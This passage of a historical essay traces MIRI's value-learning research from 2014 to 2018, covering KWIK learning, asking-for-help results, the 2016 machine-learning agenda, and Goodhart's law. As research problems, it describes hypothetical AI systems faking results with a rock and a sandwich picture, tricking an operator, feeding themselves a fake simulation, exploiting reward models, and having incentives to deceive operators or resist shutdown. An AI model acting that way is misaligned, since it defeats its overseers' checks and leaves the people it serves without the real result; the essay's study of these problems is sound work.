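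The requirement never to make mistakes causes a larger problem. When the rule to be learned requires several features at once, such as "Soviet, and sunny, and on a road", a learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and with *n* features it will be wrong at most *n* + 1 times. Li and colleagues show that a KWIK learner, which can't guess, may need a number of questions that grows as 2 to the power *n*/2. With 40 features, that would be on the order of a million questions, compared with at most 41 mistakes for the learner that guesses. According to the 2016 agenda, efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for small finite sets of hypotheses and linear rules with few dimensions. Neural networks belong to neither group. The agenda calls them "notoriously overconfident" and lists extending KWIK to them as a direction for research.

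The guarantee also depends on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is correct. Suppose the tank classifier starts with only two of the four rules, "sunny" and "Soviet and sunny". Both fit the training data. When a Soviet tank appears under clouds, both rules give the wrong answer, "no", and because they agree, the learner gives that answer instead of asking.

A system learning human values in the real world can't easily meet this condition. Taylor said in the talk that the actual universe won't be among a system's hypotheses, since "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". This is closely related to the problem of how an agent can model a world that is larger than itself and contains it, which the 2014 agenda had placed under agent design. So work on the most technical of the value problems fairly quickly ran into a problem in the theory of agents, even though its examples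 involve only photographs.

Li and colleagues had left open the case where no hypothesis is correct. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, addressed this case with an "agnostic" version of KWIK learning, which allows for some error in even the best hypothesis. They found that learning can become substantially slower even on simple problems. According to the 2016 agenda, the number of labels that people have to provide for linear rules may be exponential in the number of dimensions. If each extra dimension doubled the number, going from 10 dimensions to 30 would multiply it by about a million.

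### A prior with a grain of truth

Taylor's own work on the problem was Bayesian. The system starts with a prior Q, which gives a probability to every function *f* that could assign labels to inputs. There is also an unknown "true" prior P, which the system doesn't have. The aim is for a system with only Q to classify almost as well as if it had P. If Q could differ from P in any way whatever, there would be little hope of this, so Taylor assumed that Q contains a "grain of truth":

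Q(*f*) ≥ P(*f*) / *k*, for every *f*

In other words, Q is a mixture in which P has a share of 1/*k*, and the system doesn't know which part of the mixture is P. This is a weaker requirement than KWIK's, because P may be uncertain about the labels as long as it predicts them well.

The assumption limits how often Q can be badly wrong. For any sequence of labels, Q must assign at least 1/*k* of the probability that P assigns. If *k* is 1,000 and P predicts every label with certainty, Q must give the correct sequence a probability of at least one in a thousand. That rules out a long string of confident errors, but Q could still give the correct label a probability of only one in a thousand on a single input, and that input could be the dangerous one.

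So the system has to be able to ask. Taylor gave no algorithm in the talk, but one isn't hard to construct when P is certain. The system answers if Q, updated on the labels received so far, gives one of the two labels a probability above 1 − 1/*k*, and asks otherwise. It never answers wrongly, because the probability of the correct label can't fall below 1/*k*. Whenever it asks, Q has given the correct label a probability of at most 1 − 1/*k*, and the product of these probabilities can't fall below 1/*k* either. The system therefore asks at most *k* ln *k* questions, or about 6,900 when *k* is 1,000.

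The difficulty is that the system needs to know *k*. If the designers guess too low, the guarantee disappears, and if they guess high, the system asks more questions. Taylor reported only early results for the general problem, which suggested that a system could do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in at least some settings, such as learning from labels that arrive while it works. The 2016 agenda adds that reasoning with a full distribution of this kind would be intractable, so any practical version would need good approximations.

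### Wind patterns and brains

KWIK counts a learner's questions but doesn't distinguish good ones from silly ones. Soares's learner, which asks about wind and elevation long before it asks whether brains matter, would satisfy the definition as long as it eventually stopped asking, though the operators might stop answering before then.

In the 2016 agenda's discussion of Bayesian classifiers, a classifier with a variable for how much the light level matters would automatically become unsure about a Soviet tank under clouds. Without that variable, it would miss the ambiguity. But if designers respond by including every variable they can think of, the learner could need to ask many more questions. Suppose a thousand features, from wind speed to the presence of brains, all happen to separate the good scenes in the training data from the bad ones. Then a thousand one-feature rules fit the data,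 and a KWIK learner might need 999 questions to find the right one.

A learner that can make up its own examples would do much better in theory. It could present a scene with half of the features and eliminate half of the rules with each answer, which takes about ten questions. But the most informative scene may be one that no person can judge. *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on LessWrong, makes this point with the tank classifier. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the system would probably learn it first, and might then show its operator random fields of pixels of middling brightness. The operator would have no idea what was going on. Any answers would mostly help the system set the boundary between bright and dim, even though brightness is the wrong concept.

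Soares hoped that research on how people learn concepts might help, and cited work by Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. A child who sees three different horses takes the word "horse" to cover all horses. "All animals" also fits the examples, but it would be a strange coincidence if three animals picked at random were all horses. If one animal in a hundred were a horse, this would happen one time in a million. "All horses except Clydesdales" involves no such coincidence, but people rarely have a word for such an odd category. The child therefore has good reason to settle on "all horses" without asking anyone.

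A value learner with the same sense of what people find natural could skip the questions about wind. But much of that sense is knowledge about people, so acquiring it would again involve operator modelling. Taylor and colleagues asked that a system query its user "only when necessary", but the methods they surveyed mostly deal with when a system should be unsure, and less with which uncertainties are worth a person's time.

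### Asking for help, 2024 to 2026

Later theory has made more progress on the guarantee than on the choice of questions. Some of the strongest results come from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that faces a long series of situations and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over the whole series. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step would score 99.9% on an average, but it has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

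Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, meaning that copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. Even so, their first result is negative. In general, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one for sure. The proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in the others. An agent that asks only occasionally never asks about most of the sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but there are enough of them to push the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe towards zero.

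To get a positive result, they also assumed that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless. Their agent mostly follows a standard algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor so far. Before acting, it compares the current situation with past ones in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and asks the mentor if none is close enough. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks both fall to zero.

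This avoids the worst part of KWIK's realizability assumption, because the agent needs a policy in its class that matches the mentor rather than a hypothesis that matches the universe. However, the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. With *n* features describing each situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million steps would allow about 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten.

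The problem of relevance also remains, because it is now part of the distance measure. A measure based on pixels might well place a Soviet tank under clouds closer to an American tank under clouds than to a Soviet tank in the sun, and the agent would then treat a new situation as familiar. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know which features its distances come from, and that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances. Local generalization still has to hold for those distances, so somebody or something must already have worked out which differences matter.

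The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent can achieve high reward as well as avoid disaster when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, under similar assumptions. They show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense will also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent needs no prior knowledge of its environment and gradually becomes self-sufficient. But the number of features matters here too. With ten features, halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

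In both papers the agent learns what the mentor would do, which is easier than learning what the mentor values, and the mentor's own performance is the yardstick. An approach that leaves more room to do better than the mentor comes from Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent is a cautious version of AIXI that maximises a given reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and potentially a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it can expect drops to −1 or below. In the simplest case, it expects a reward of 1 for ever unless something goes wrong, and −L for ever if it does. If *p* is the probability of something going wrong, then:

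value = (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−L) = 1 − *p* × (1 + L)

The value reaches −1 when *p* is 2/(1 + L). With L set to 999, the agent gives up control once even its best plan carries a risk of one in 500. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them, but they do this less often over time. At step one million, the chance of such a takeover is 1%.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent does at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps, and that when it acts on its own, it never causes any sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The second result is attractive because nobody has to list the possible disasters in advance. But "sufficiently simple" refers to the length of the shortest program that can recognise the event, so the agent may still cause a harm that takes a long program to recognise, even if no mentor has caused it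 before. Ten years after Taylor's talk, the Bayesian version of asking for help also still depends on realizability, the assumption that the agent's prior includes the true environment, and nobody can run AIXI itself on a real computer.

An idea related to KWIK also appears in methods for training AI systems on human feedback. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output, and then train the AI system to score well on it. The system may find outputs that the reward model rates highly but people would not. One remedy, which Ebtekar and Cohen attribute to Coste and colleagues, is to use several reward models and maximise the lowest score among them. Disagreement then counts against an output, whereas in KWIK it would lead to a question. This saves people's time, but it leaves the ambiguity unresolved and may rule out outputs that people would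 have liked. It also fails when all the models have learned the same shortcut, which could happen if they all trained on the same sunny and cloudy photographs.

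## 2016 and 2017: the machine-learning agenda, from launch to reduction

Ambiguity identification was one of eight topics in a programme that MIRI expected to take about half of its research time. MIRI (2016) first announced the programme that May, in a post by Taylor. The institute's older work took no position on when AI would match people at general reasoning, or on what such a system would look like. But neural networks had recently done well enough to suggest that fairly simple methods could be very powerful. Taylor therefore proposed to study the narrower case in which techniques like those of 2016 turn out to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason about as wide a range of subjects as people can.

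Slides for a workshop that August (MIRI, 2016) list the programme's assumptions: AGI might arrive within 20 years, and it might be substantially similar to the machine learning of the day. MIRI was betting that work on this case would be useful, since it left the least time to prepare.

The remaining assumption was that researchers could make progress on task-directed AI, which carries out a limited task and stops when it has done it well enough. Taylor contrasted this with what Bostrom calls a sovereign, a system that tries to improve the world at large over the long term. Choosing task-directed AI makes the value problem smaller, because a cooking robot needs a concept of dinner and of what it must not damage while making it, but not a full account of what is good for humanity. None of the eight topics deals with what people would want if they knew more, or with whose wishes should count.

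Even so, the programme was meant to give values more attention. In MIRI's August strategy update, MIRI (2016), Soares wrote that value specification had been a low priority in 2015, but that it and error tolerance were "much higher priorities" under the new agenda. He expected modest progress on both by the end of the year. Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of the research team, were to spend most of their time on the agenda for at least a year. Taylor hoped that it would be easier to collaborate with machine-learning researchers on these problems than on logical uncertainty. In June, the machine-learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which covers several of the same problems but stays closer to existing systems.

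### The eight topics

Taylor and colleagues kept two of the 2014 headings, value specification and error tolerance, and wrote that some of their eight topics belong to one, some to the other, and some to both. They didn't assign every topic to a heading, so the last column below is a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Topic | What the researchers wanted | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | A classifier that notices when its training data don't settle a case, and asks | Values |
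| Robust human imitation | A system that does a difficult task as a trusted person would | Both |
| Informed oversight | A system that helps people judge its work, for example by listing the books its novel copies from | Both |
| Generalizable environmental goals | A system that pursues a result in the world, and not just the appearance of one | Values |
| Conservative concepts | A system that makes normal examples of what people ask for, and no freakish ones | Both |
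| Impact measures | A system that builds a house without stripping the neighbours' houses for materials | Error tolerance |
| Mild optimization | A system that makes 1,000 paperclips without using every resource it can get to be sure of the number | Error tolerance |
| Averting instrumental incentives | A system with no motive to deceive its operators or resist being switched off | Error tolerance |

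Value specification and error tolerance overlap. A system that is unsure of its goal, and believes that only its operators know the right one, has a reason to treat them carefully, so value learning can reduce the incentive to deceive them. But the incentive returns as soon as the system becomes confidently wrong about its goal. Taylor and colleagues imagined a learner that concludes that people value only the sensation of pleasure, which would give it strong reasons to gather resources and put as many people as possible on opiates.

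### Imitating a trusted person

A system that identifies ambiguity consults a person when its training data don't cover a case. Taylor and colleagues extended this idea by making consultation the whole goal. The system would do what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think. Nobody would have to write down human values, because the person it imitates already has them.

They took the case for this goal from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had suggested many of the initial ideas for the agenda. Christiano argued that if the system pursues the goal correctly, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted person had the system's abilities. That is reassuring only to the extent that one would trust the person with those abilities.

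Training a system to imitate a person requires a score that rises whenever the imitation improves, which is hard to define. If the score is defined carelessly, the system might raise it by performing brain surgery on the person to find out what they would have done. Taylor and colleagues simplified the problem to a system that answers written questions as one particular person would, after training on many of that person's earlier answers. One candidate method was the generative adversarial network, in which a second system is trained to tell the first one's answers from the person's, and the first is trained to fool it. But the first system learns to imitate only what the second can detect. If the second can assess grammar but not content, the first will learn to write grammatical sentences that may be wrong.

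Inverse reinforcement learning has a different weakness. It assumes that people act to maximise some reward, but the agenda notes that they are "often irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral".

It was also unclear whether imitation would work for the tasks that matter most. To imitate a topologist answering a question or an engineer designing a jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of that person. Building the model could be harder than training a system to design engines directly. It would also bring back operator modelling, one of the 2014 problems that imitation had seemed to avoid. In its July announcement, MIRI wrote that strict imitation probably couldn't be made efficient, and treated it as an extreme case useful to study.

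### A sandwich in the room

Soares had argued in 2015 that designers need to score what happens in the world rather than what the system observes. Taylor and colleagues turned this into a training problem with the modest goal of putting food in a room. The designers might place objects on a scale in front of a camera, label the readings from food as good, and have someone in the room press a button whenever food is there. A system could pass all these checks with a rock of the right weight and a printed picture of a sandwich, provided it also tricked the person into pressing the button. Better sensors would make the trick harder, but a more capable system might still manage it.

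Their proposal begins with a system that has already learned a model of the world. The designers put a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and record which state the system then takes the world to be in. They call this state *G*, and score any other state *S* by how close it is to *G*:

U(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖

Here φ reduces a very detailed state to a short list of numbers, its features. The score is minus the distance between these features and those of *G*, so the best possible score is zero, when the two match. Whether the score favours the right states therefore depends on which features φ keeps. They have to place a real sandwich close to *G* and the rock with the picture far away.

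Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing features that help predict what the system would observe after each action it could take. The picture and the sandwich look the same from the camera's current position, but different if the system moves the camera. Features that predict the results of moving the camera must therefore differ between the two.

A more thorough deception defeats this. Suppose the system unplugs its camera and scale and connects itself to a simulation in which a sandwich is visible from every angle. Whatever it does next, its observations will match those from a room with a real sandwich, so φ may give the two states the same features. Taylor and colleagues considered the moment before the system enters the simulation, when it could still turn back and see that there is no sandwich. This state should be far from *G*. If φ also has to change slowly from one moment to the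 next, the first state inside the simulation can't be close to *G* either. For example, if the last state outside is 10 units from *G* and the features can move by at most 1 unit per step, the first state inside is at least 9 units away.

The argument has gaps. Once the system has spent ten steps inside the simulation, the speed limit no longer rules anything out. The same reasoning counts against an honest delivery. Just before the sandwich arrives, the system could still turn back and leave the room without one, so a slow φ would have trouble registering the sandwich when it came. Slowness helps only if real deliveries take many steps and self-deception takes few, but a system could enter its simulation gradually. Taylor and colleagues presented the idea as plausible and worth exploring, but had not yet done the formal work.

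The proposal also does not remove the need for ontology identification, because *G* is a state of the system's present world-model. If the system later replaces that model, someone or something has to identify the sandwich again in the new one.

### Burritos, screwdrivers and the cat

A system that pursues a real result may still produce a version of it that nobody wanted. Taylor's example in May was a system that studies 100 burritos made by people and then makes more. By default it would make tiny ones, because they are cheaper and still burritos. In the agenda, she and her colleagues used screwdrivers instead, with a system that is given 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things.

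The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably includes very tiny screwdrivers. The narrowest rule, which includes only the 10,000 examples, is useless, because the system can't copy any of them exactly and would report that it can't make a screwdriver. A conservative concept lies somewhere between these two rules, but nobody knew how to define it.

One obvious method is to train a classifier and have the system make whatever the classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver. But a classifier that sorts ordinary objects well can fail badly here, because the system searches for the highest-scoring object, which may be very unlike the training examples. Researchers had already found images that meant nothing to people but that neural networks labelled with great confidence. An adversarial network might instead be too strict, because if the system didn't have the exact shades of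 paint in the training examples, the network could tell every new screwdriver from the originals and reject them all.

MIRI's cooking robot shows how conservative concepts relate to ambiguity identification. A robot that identifies ambiguity asks its operator whether cats are food, while one with a conservative concept of food assumes they aren't, because wrongly excluding a food is safer than wrongly including a pet. Taylor and colleagues suggested that one method might serve for both, if a conservative concept consists of the cases that are unambiguously positive. For a KWIK learner, this would mean treating "don't know" as "no". The operator would have fewer questions to answer, but a missing hypothesis would cause the same problem as before. If none of the learner's hypotheses takes size into account, they will all classify a tiny screwdriver as a screwdriver.

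### The chart and the new titles

MIRI's July announcement included a chart that matched the new topics with those of the 2014 agenda and of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" under two headings, high reliability and error tolerance. MIRI put generalizable environmental goals under reliability, beside realistic world-models and ontology identification, and the other seven topics under error tolerance. Ambiguity identification was among the seven, although the agenda itself gives it as an example of value specification. It is the only one of the four problems in the 2014 section on values that appears in the chart.

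The agendas' titles also changed. In May, Taylor had called the programme "value alignment for advanced machine learning systems", but by July its name no longer included "value". In the same announcement, MIRI renamed the 2014 agenda from "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" to "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" to make clearer how the two agendas differed. The new title put the theory of agents first, though the text still had its section on values.

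MIRI presented the chart as a guide to some rough correspondences and went on scoring its progress on value specification as a separate category until the following spring, so the chart should not be read as a decision to drop values. MIRI had, however, changed where the work was supposed to happen. In August, Soares described the machine-learning agenda as mainly about error tolerance and value specification. By March 2017, MIRI was reporting good progress on "agent foundations" but slow progress on those two subjects. Work on values now depended largely on whether a small new team kept going.

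### Results and departures

In MIRI's *2016 in review*, published in March 2017, chief operating officer Malo Bourgon rated the year's progress on value specification as "weak-to-modest". That progress included posts by Taylor and Ryan Carey on online learning, in which a system learns from labels that arrive while it works. Carey had joined in September 2016 to assist Taylor. Bourgon wrote that progress on the new agenda's subjects fell short because the investigations were still very preliminary and because staff had spent much of the year writing up results and proposals. Soares considered spending so much time on write-ups one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

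MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) converts these ratings to numbers, with 1 for limited progress, 3 for modest and 5 for sizable. Soares's forecasts are in brackets.

| Research area | Progress in 2015 | Progress in 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
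| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

Naturalized induction belongs to the work on realistic world-models. The high scores for 2016 are due in large part to logical induction, Scott Garrabrant's method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. The scores are MIRI's impressions of its own work, so small differences mean little. Value specification scored higher in 2016 than in 2015 but fell short of the forecast, although MIRI had made it a priority that year.

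MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left and that four full-time researchers had joined: Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. It said research priorities had "shifted somewhat" as a result.

In its late review of 2017, MIRI wrote that it still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. MIRI attributed the year's largest gap between planned and actual spending to the agenda's researchers moving on, "on good terms", to other projects.

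### Why the work shrank

Staff losses clearly mattered. Two of the three people named in May 2016 had left after little more than a year, including the one in charge. They were probably hard to replace, since MIRI's review of 2017 says that MIRI used to require new hires to share its taste in research extremely closely. But four researchers joined as two left, and donors gave MIRI about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the 2016 total. MIRI had the people and the money to continue the agenda if that had seemed its best opportunity.

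MIRI also had doubts about the agenda before anyone's departure was announced. In March 2017 it wrote that it "remains to be seen" how tractable the new problems were, and on March 21 Soares recorded the lowest possible forecast for value specification. His forecasts cover only public results and depend partly on how many hours MIRI planned to spend, so they don't measure difficulty alone. By April, Taylor was working with Eisenstat and Garrabrant on a different question, whether some procedures for reasoning could produce subagents with their own goals.

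MIRI still accepted the rationale for the agenda. In April, it reported that its research staff thought AGI before 2035 somewhat more likely than they had a year or two earlier, and gave more weight to scenarios in which AGI would resemble existing machine learning. If anything, this was a reason to do more of the 2016 work. Outside criticism doesn't explain the reduction either, because Open Philanthropy's reservations in September 2016 were mainly about agent foundations, the agenda that MIRI kept.

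Taylor's explanation is that the problems were very hard. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, a personal statement from 2017, she wrote that she had mostly chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable. Researchers working on logical uncertainty had a strong intuition that a solution existed before they found one. For environmental goals, they knew that existing methods were flawed and that people somehow do better, which wasn't enough to work from. Taylor doubted that the problem had a recognisable mathematical statement. In the argument about slow features, for example, each step is plausible but there is no theorem to prove or refute. She had come to think that such problems were philosophically hard, so that formalising current ideas about them would fail. In hindsight, her work on ambiguity identification also looked like a dead end to her, though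 she wasn't very confident of that.

Taylor pointed out that the comparison with agent foundations isn't quite even. The 2016 agenda aimed to solve the whole alignment problem, including the choice of goal, for a designer who already has powerful learning systems. That exposed difficulties that researchers working on agent foundations could leave for later. MIRI's scores therefore partly reflect how much of the problem each agenda covered.

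She also admitted that the official story had been somewhat misleading. Although she was in charge of the agenda and MIRI had announced that she would concentrate on it for a year, she mostly did other things. Around September 2016 she worked on logical induction, and in November and December on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She spent the first months of 2017 on the subagent problem and questions of strategy.

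The verdict "less obviously tractable" is weaker than it sounds because it rests on a short, distracted attempt. But that doesn't make the departures the main cause. Taylor had kept turning to other subjects well before she left, and she thought this was perhaps because these problems were so hard. Most likely, the theoretical methods she preferred produced results too slowly, she shifted to work where progress came faster, and the departures then ended much of what remained. She concluded only that the problems had turned out to be poorly suited to theory alone, not that nobody could solve them.

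## 2017 and 2018: value learning is moved under robust delegation

MIRI rearranged its theoretical research in the same year that it cut back its machine-learning agenda. Scott Garrabrant, the research lead for agent foundations, sorted the work into four categories, which MIRI published in its December 2017 fundraising post.

- Decision theory asks how an agent should choose when it is part of the world that its choice affects.
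- Embedded world-models (at first "naturalized world-models") covers how such an agent can model a world larger than itself.
- Robust delegation is about how one agent can trust another to carry out tasks for it.
- Subsystem alignment is about keeping the parts of a single agent from working against each other.

That post mentions values in only one sentence, which places the value learning problem and most of the 2016 agenda under robust delegation. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) says that robust delegation had absorbed most of the problems MIRI was working on under the older headings of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value learning. Robust delegation's central problems were now value learning, Vingean reflection, informed oversight and corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction). MIRI also added a fifth category, "other", for progress on the 2016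 agenda that was closer to machine learning than to agent foundations. So within a few months, work on the 2016 topics could fall under either robust delegation or "other", depending on the approach.

### What the progress scores measure

MIRI scored its progress on robust delegation at 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for 2015, 2016 and 2017, while value specification never scored above 2. The 2018 plans also give the scores under the old headings, which show where the new scores came from. Forecasts are in brackets, and the 2018 result comes from MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

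| Heading | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | no score (2) |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) | no score (2) |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) | no score (1) |
| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 (2) |

Up to the 2018 forecast, every figure in the bottom row equals the highest of the three above it. This fits MIRI's explanation that it rated the most important results of a year, so that one large result counts for more than many small ones. Vingean reflection had the highest score in all three years, so the 3, 4 and 4 in the bottom row would have been the same if nobody at MIRI had worked on values.

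MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists only two papers under value specification. Both are by Kaj Sotala, a research associate, and they cover how a machine might learn human concepts and how to define human values for a value learner. MIRI had planned to spend less time on Vingean reflection in 2016, but logical induction unexpectedly solved several open "tiling" problems, which concern whether an agent can trust its successors and future selves to keep pursuing its goals.

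Merging the headings also hid a bad forecast. For 2016, MIRI had expected little progress on Vingean reflection and modest progress on the other two subjects, but the opposite happened. Under the merged heading, the forecast was 3 and the result was 4, so the forecast looks nearly right. MIRI itself warned that the new categories made its predictions look more accurate than they had been.

From 2018, values had no separate score. Garrabrant gave robust delegation a 1 for that year, and MIRI thought the most significant public result was again about tiling, this time by Sam Eisenstat. Some work on values continued. Demski wrote a second post on pointers to value, about the environmental goals of the 2016 agenda, and the research associate Stuart Armstrong worked on inferring the preferences of irrational agents. The low score is weak evidence about the year as a whole, because MIRI kept more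 of its research private than Garrabrant had expected when he made the forecast.

### Emmy and her successor

Demski and Garrabrant published the reasoning behind the four categories in the autumn of 2018, using a comparison of two agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. No screen or controller marks where she ends and the world begins, she is smaller than the world she has to model, she can alter herself, and she consists of parts that could come into conflict. These four complications suggested the four categories, though Demski and Garrabrant stress that the categories are entangled.

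Robust delegation comes mostly from the third complication. Emmy may not yet be capable enough to achieve her goals, so she may build tools, build a successor or simply learn, and whatever results has to keep pursuing what she wanted. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a principal-agent problem with an odd balance of power, in which the initial agent decides exactly what the successor will be, but the successor is much more intelligent. A human who builds an AI system is in this position, as is an AI system that builds a better one. They think any agent that relies on its future self is too. They compare the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that won't lose sight of its purpose.

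In robust delegation, value learning is the successor agent's part of the problem. The successor has to learn the goals of an initial agent that is less intelligent than itself and inconsistent.

In a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Robust Delegation*, Garrabrant argued that choosing a successor belongs in the theory of agents. He admitted that it seems less fundamental to agency than making decisions or having models. But an agent inside the world has to keep pursuing its goals over time, and its future self is just another part of its environment, so making a successor and preserving its own goals are the same problem. Garrabrant thought they feel different to people only because people find it much easier to change over time than to clone themselves and change the clone.

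This argument works well for the half of the value problem that concerns keeping a goal, but less well for the half that concerns acquiring one. An agent that plans for its future self already has its goal in some form that it can use, and perhaps copy. Someone who builds a cooking robot has no goal in such a form to give it. Demski and Garrabrant partly answer this by pointing out that an AI system, too, may not fully understand its own goals. But they also write that someone who constructs another agent, instead of relying on a future self, will "more directly face a problem of value loading". The two cases have a lot in common, but the difference between them is close to what MIRI used to call value specification.

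### Playing a game with a toddler

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the successor's difficulty with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In the game, a robot tries to help a person while working out what that person wants. They ask readers, who usually imagine themselves as the person, to imagine being the robot and helping a toddler.

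The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything. Or the toddler may have a goal that depends on a view of the world that the helper can see makes no sense, such as wanting to put the moon in the bath. A helper who chooses the questions can also make the toddler appear to want almost anything. For example, a toddler who is offered only peas or carrots and picks carrots appears to love them, but would no longer appear to if cake were also offered.

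In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had described operator modelling as a problem of extracting preferences from an ever more accurate model of a person. The toddler example adds a problem of supervision. A helper is useful because it is more capable than the person it helps, but that makes the person a poor judge of its work. Demski and Garrabrant cite here a recent theorem by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about how little an irrational agent's behaviour reveals of its preferences.

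They find the same imbalance in decision theory. An agent can stay consistent over time by choosing in advance how it will react to every possible observation. With two possible actions and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plans, and with thirty observations there are more than a billion. The agent has to choose one at the start, when it knows least. People who tried to write down beforehand what a robot should do in every situation would have the same trouble.

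The initial agent needs a reason to trust its successor that doesn't depend on predicting everything the successor will do. Reasoning about a successor in this way is called Vingean reflection. For example, a driver who visits a new city plans the route but not each step, and leaves the rest to a future self. This kind of trust is surprisingly difficult to formalise. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so for no reason may put a task off for ever, since they can always do it later. The existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as one that aims for a "good enough" threshold.

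### Goodhart's law

Demski and Garrabrant name two main problems with loading values into another agent. The first is that people don't know exactly what they want. The second, Goodhart's law, is that optimization amplifies small differences between what people say they want and what they really want. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, such as a count of smiling faces for happiness. It can track the goal closely and still be a bad thing to maximize.

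The chapter distinguishes four ways in which this happens, following a taxonomy that Garrabrant had worked out in 2017 and published with David Manheim.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest type. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a fairly good team, but it will be predictably worse than the usual relation between height and ability would suggest. This happens because top scores on a noisy measure reflect luck as well as ability.

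Demski and Garrabrant give a numerical example. Suppose a robot chooses among four recipes whose true quality *y* comes from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so nearly all values of *y* lie between −3 and 3. The robot sees only a score *x*, which is equally likely to be *y* plus 10 or *y* minus 10. The score is unbiased because the errors for any recipe average to zero.

| Recipe | True quality *y* | Error | Score *x* | Bayes estimate of *y* |
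|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1.5 | −10 | −8.5 | 1.5 |
| Curry | 0.3 | +10 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Stew | −0.9 | −10 | −10.9 | −0.9 |
| Rice | −1.2 | +10 | 8.8 | −1.2 |

A robot that trusts the scores cooks the curry, expecting a quality of 10.3 and getting 0.3. A Bayesian robot reasons that a score of 10.3 means a true quality of either 0.3 or 20.3, and infers 0.3 because recipes of quality 20.3 practically never occur. It correctly infers the quality of every other recipe in the same way, so it cooks the soup.

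A Bayesian correction rarely helps this much. If the errors also followed a bell curve with a variance of 1, the best estimate of quality would be half the score. A recipe that scored 3 would get an estimate of 1.5, and the robot would no longer overestimate its chosen recipe on average. But halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the robot would still cook the same dinner.

The method also depends on knowing how the errors are distributed. Suppose they are really plus or minus 12, but the robot still believes they are plus or minus 10. The curry now scores 12.3 and the soup −10.5. The robot infers qualities of 2.3 and −0.5, so it goes back to cooking the curry. Demski and Garrabrant name two obstacles to using Bayes here. The calculation is often too hard to carry out, and the result is trustworthy only under realizability, the assumption that had already limited KWIK and the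 rest of the work on ambiguity.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when a strong search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal are correlated. Soares's animatronics fit this description well, though the chapter doesn't make the comparison. Counting happy faces is a decent measure of happiness among the things that exist today, but it fails completely among the things a powerful system could build. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem, because it stays within the familiar range.

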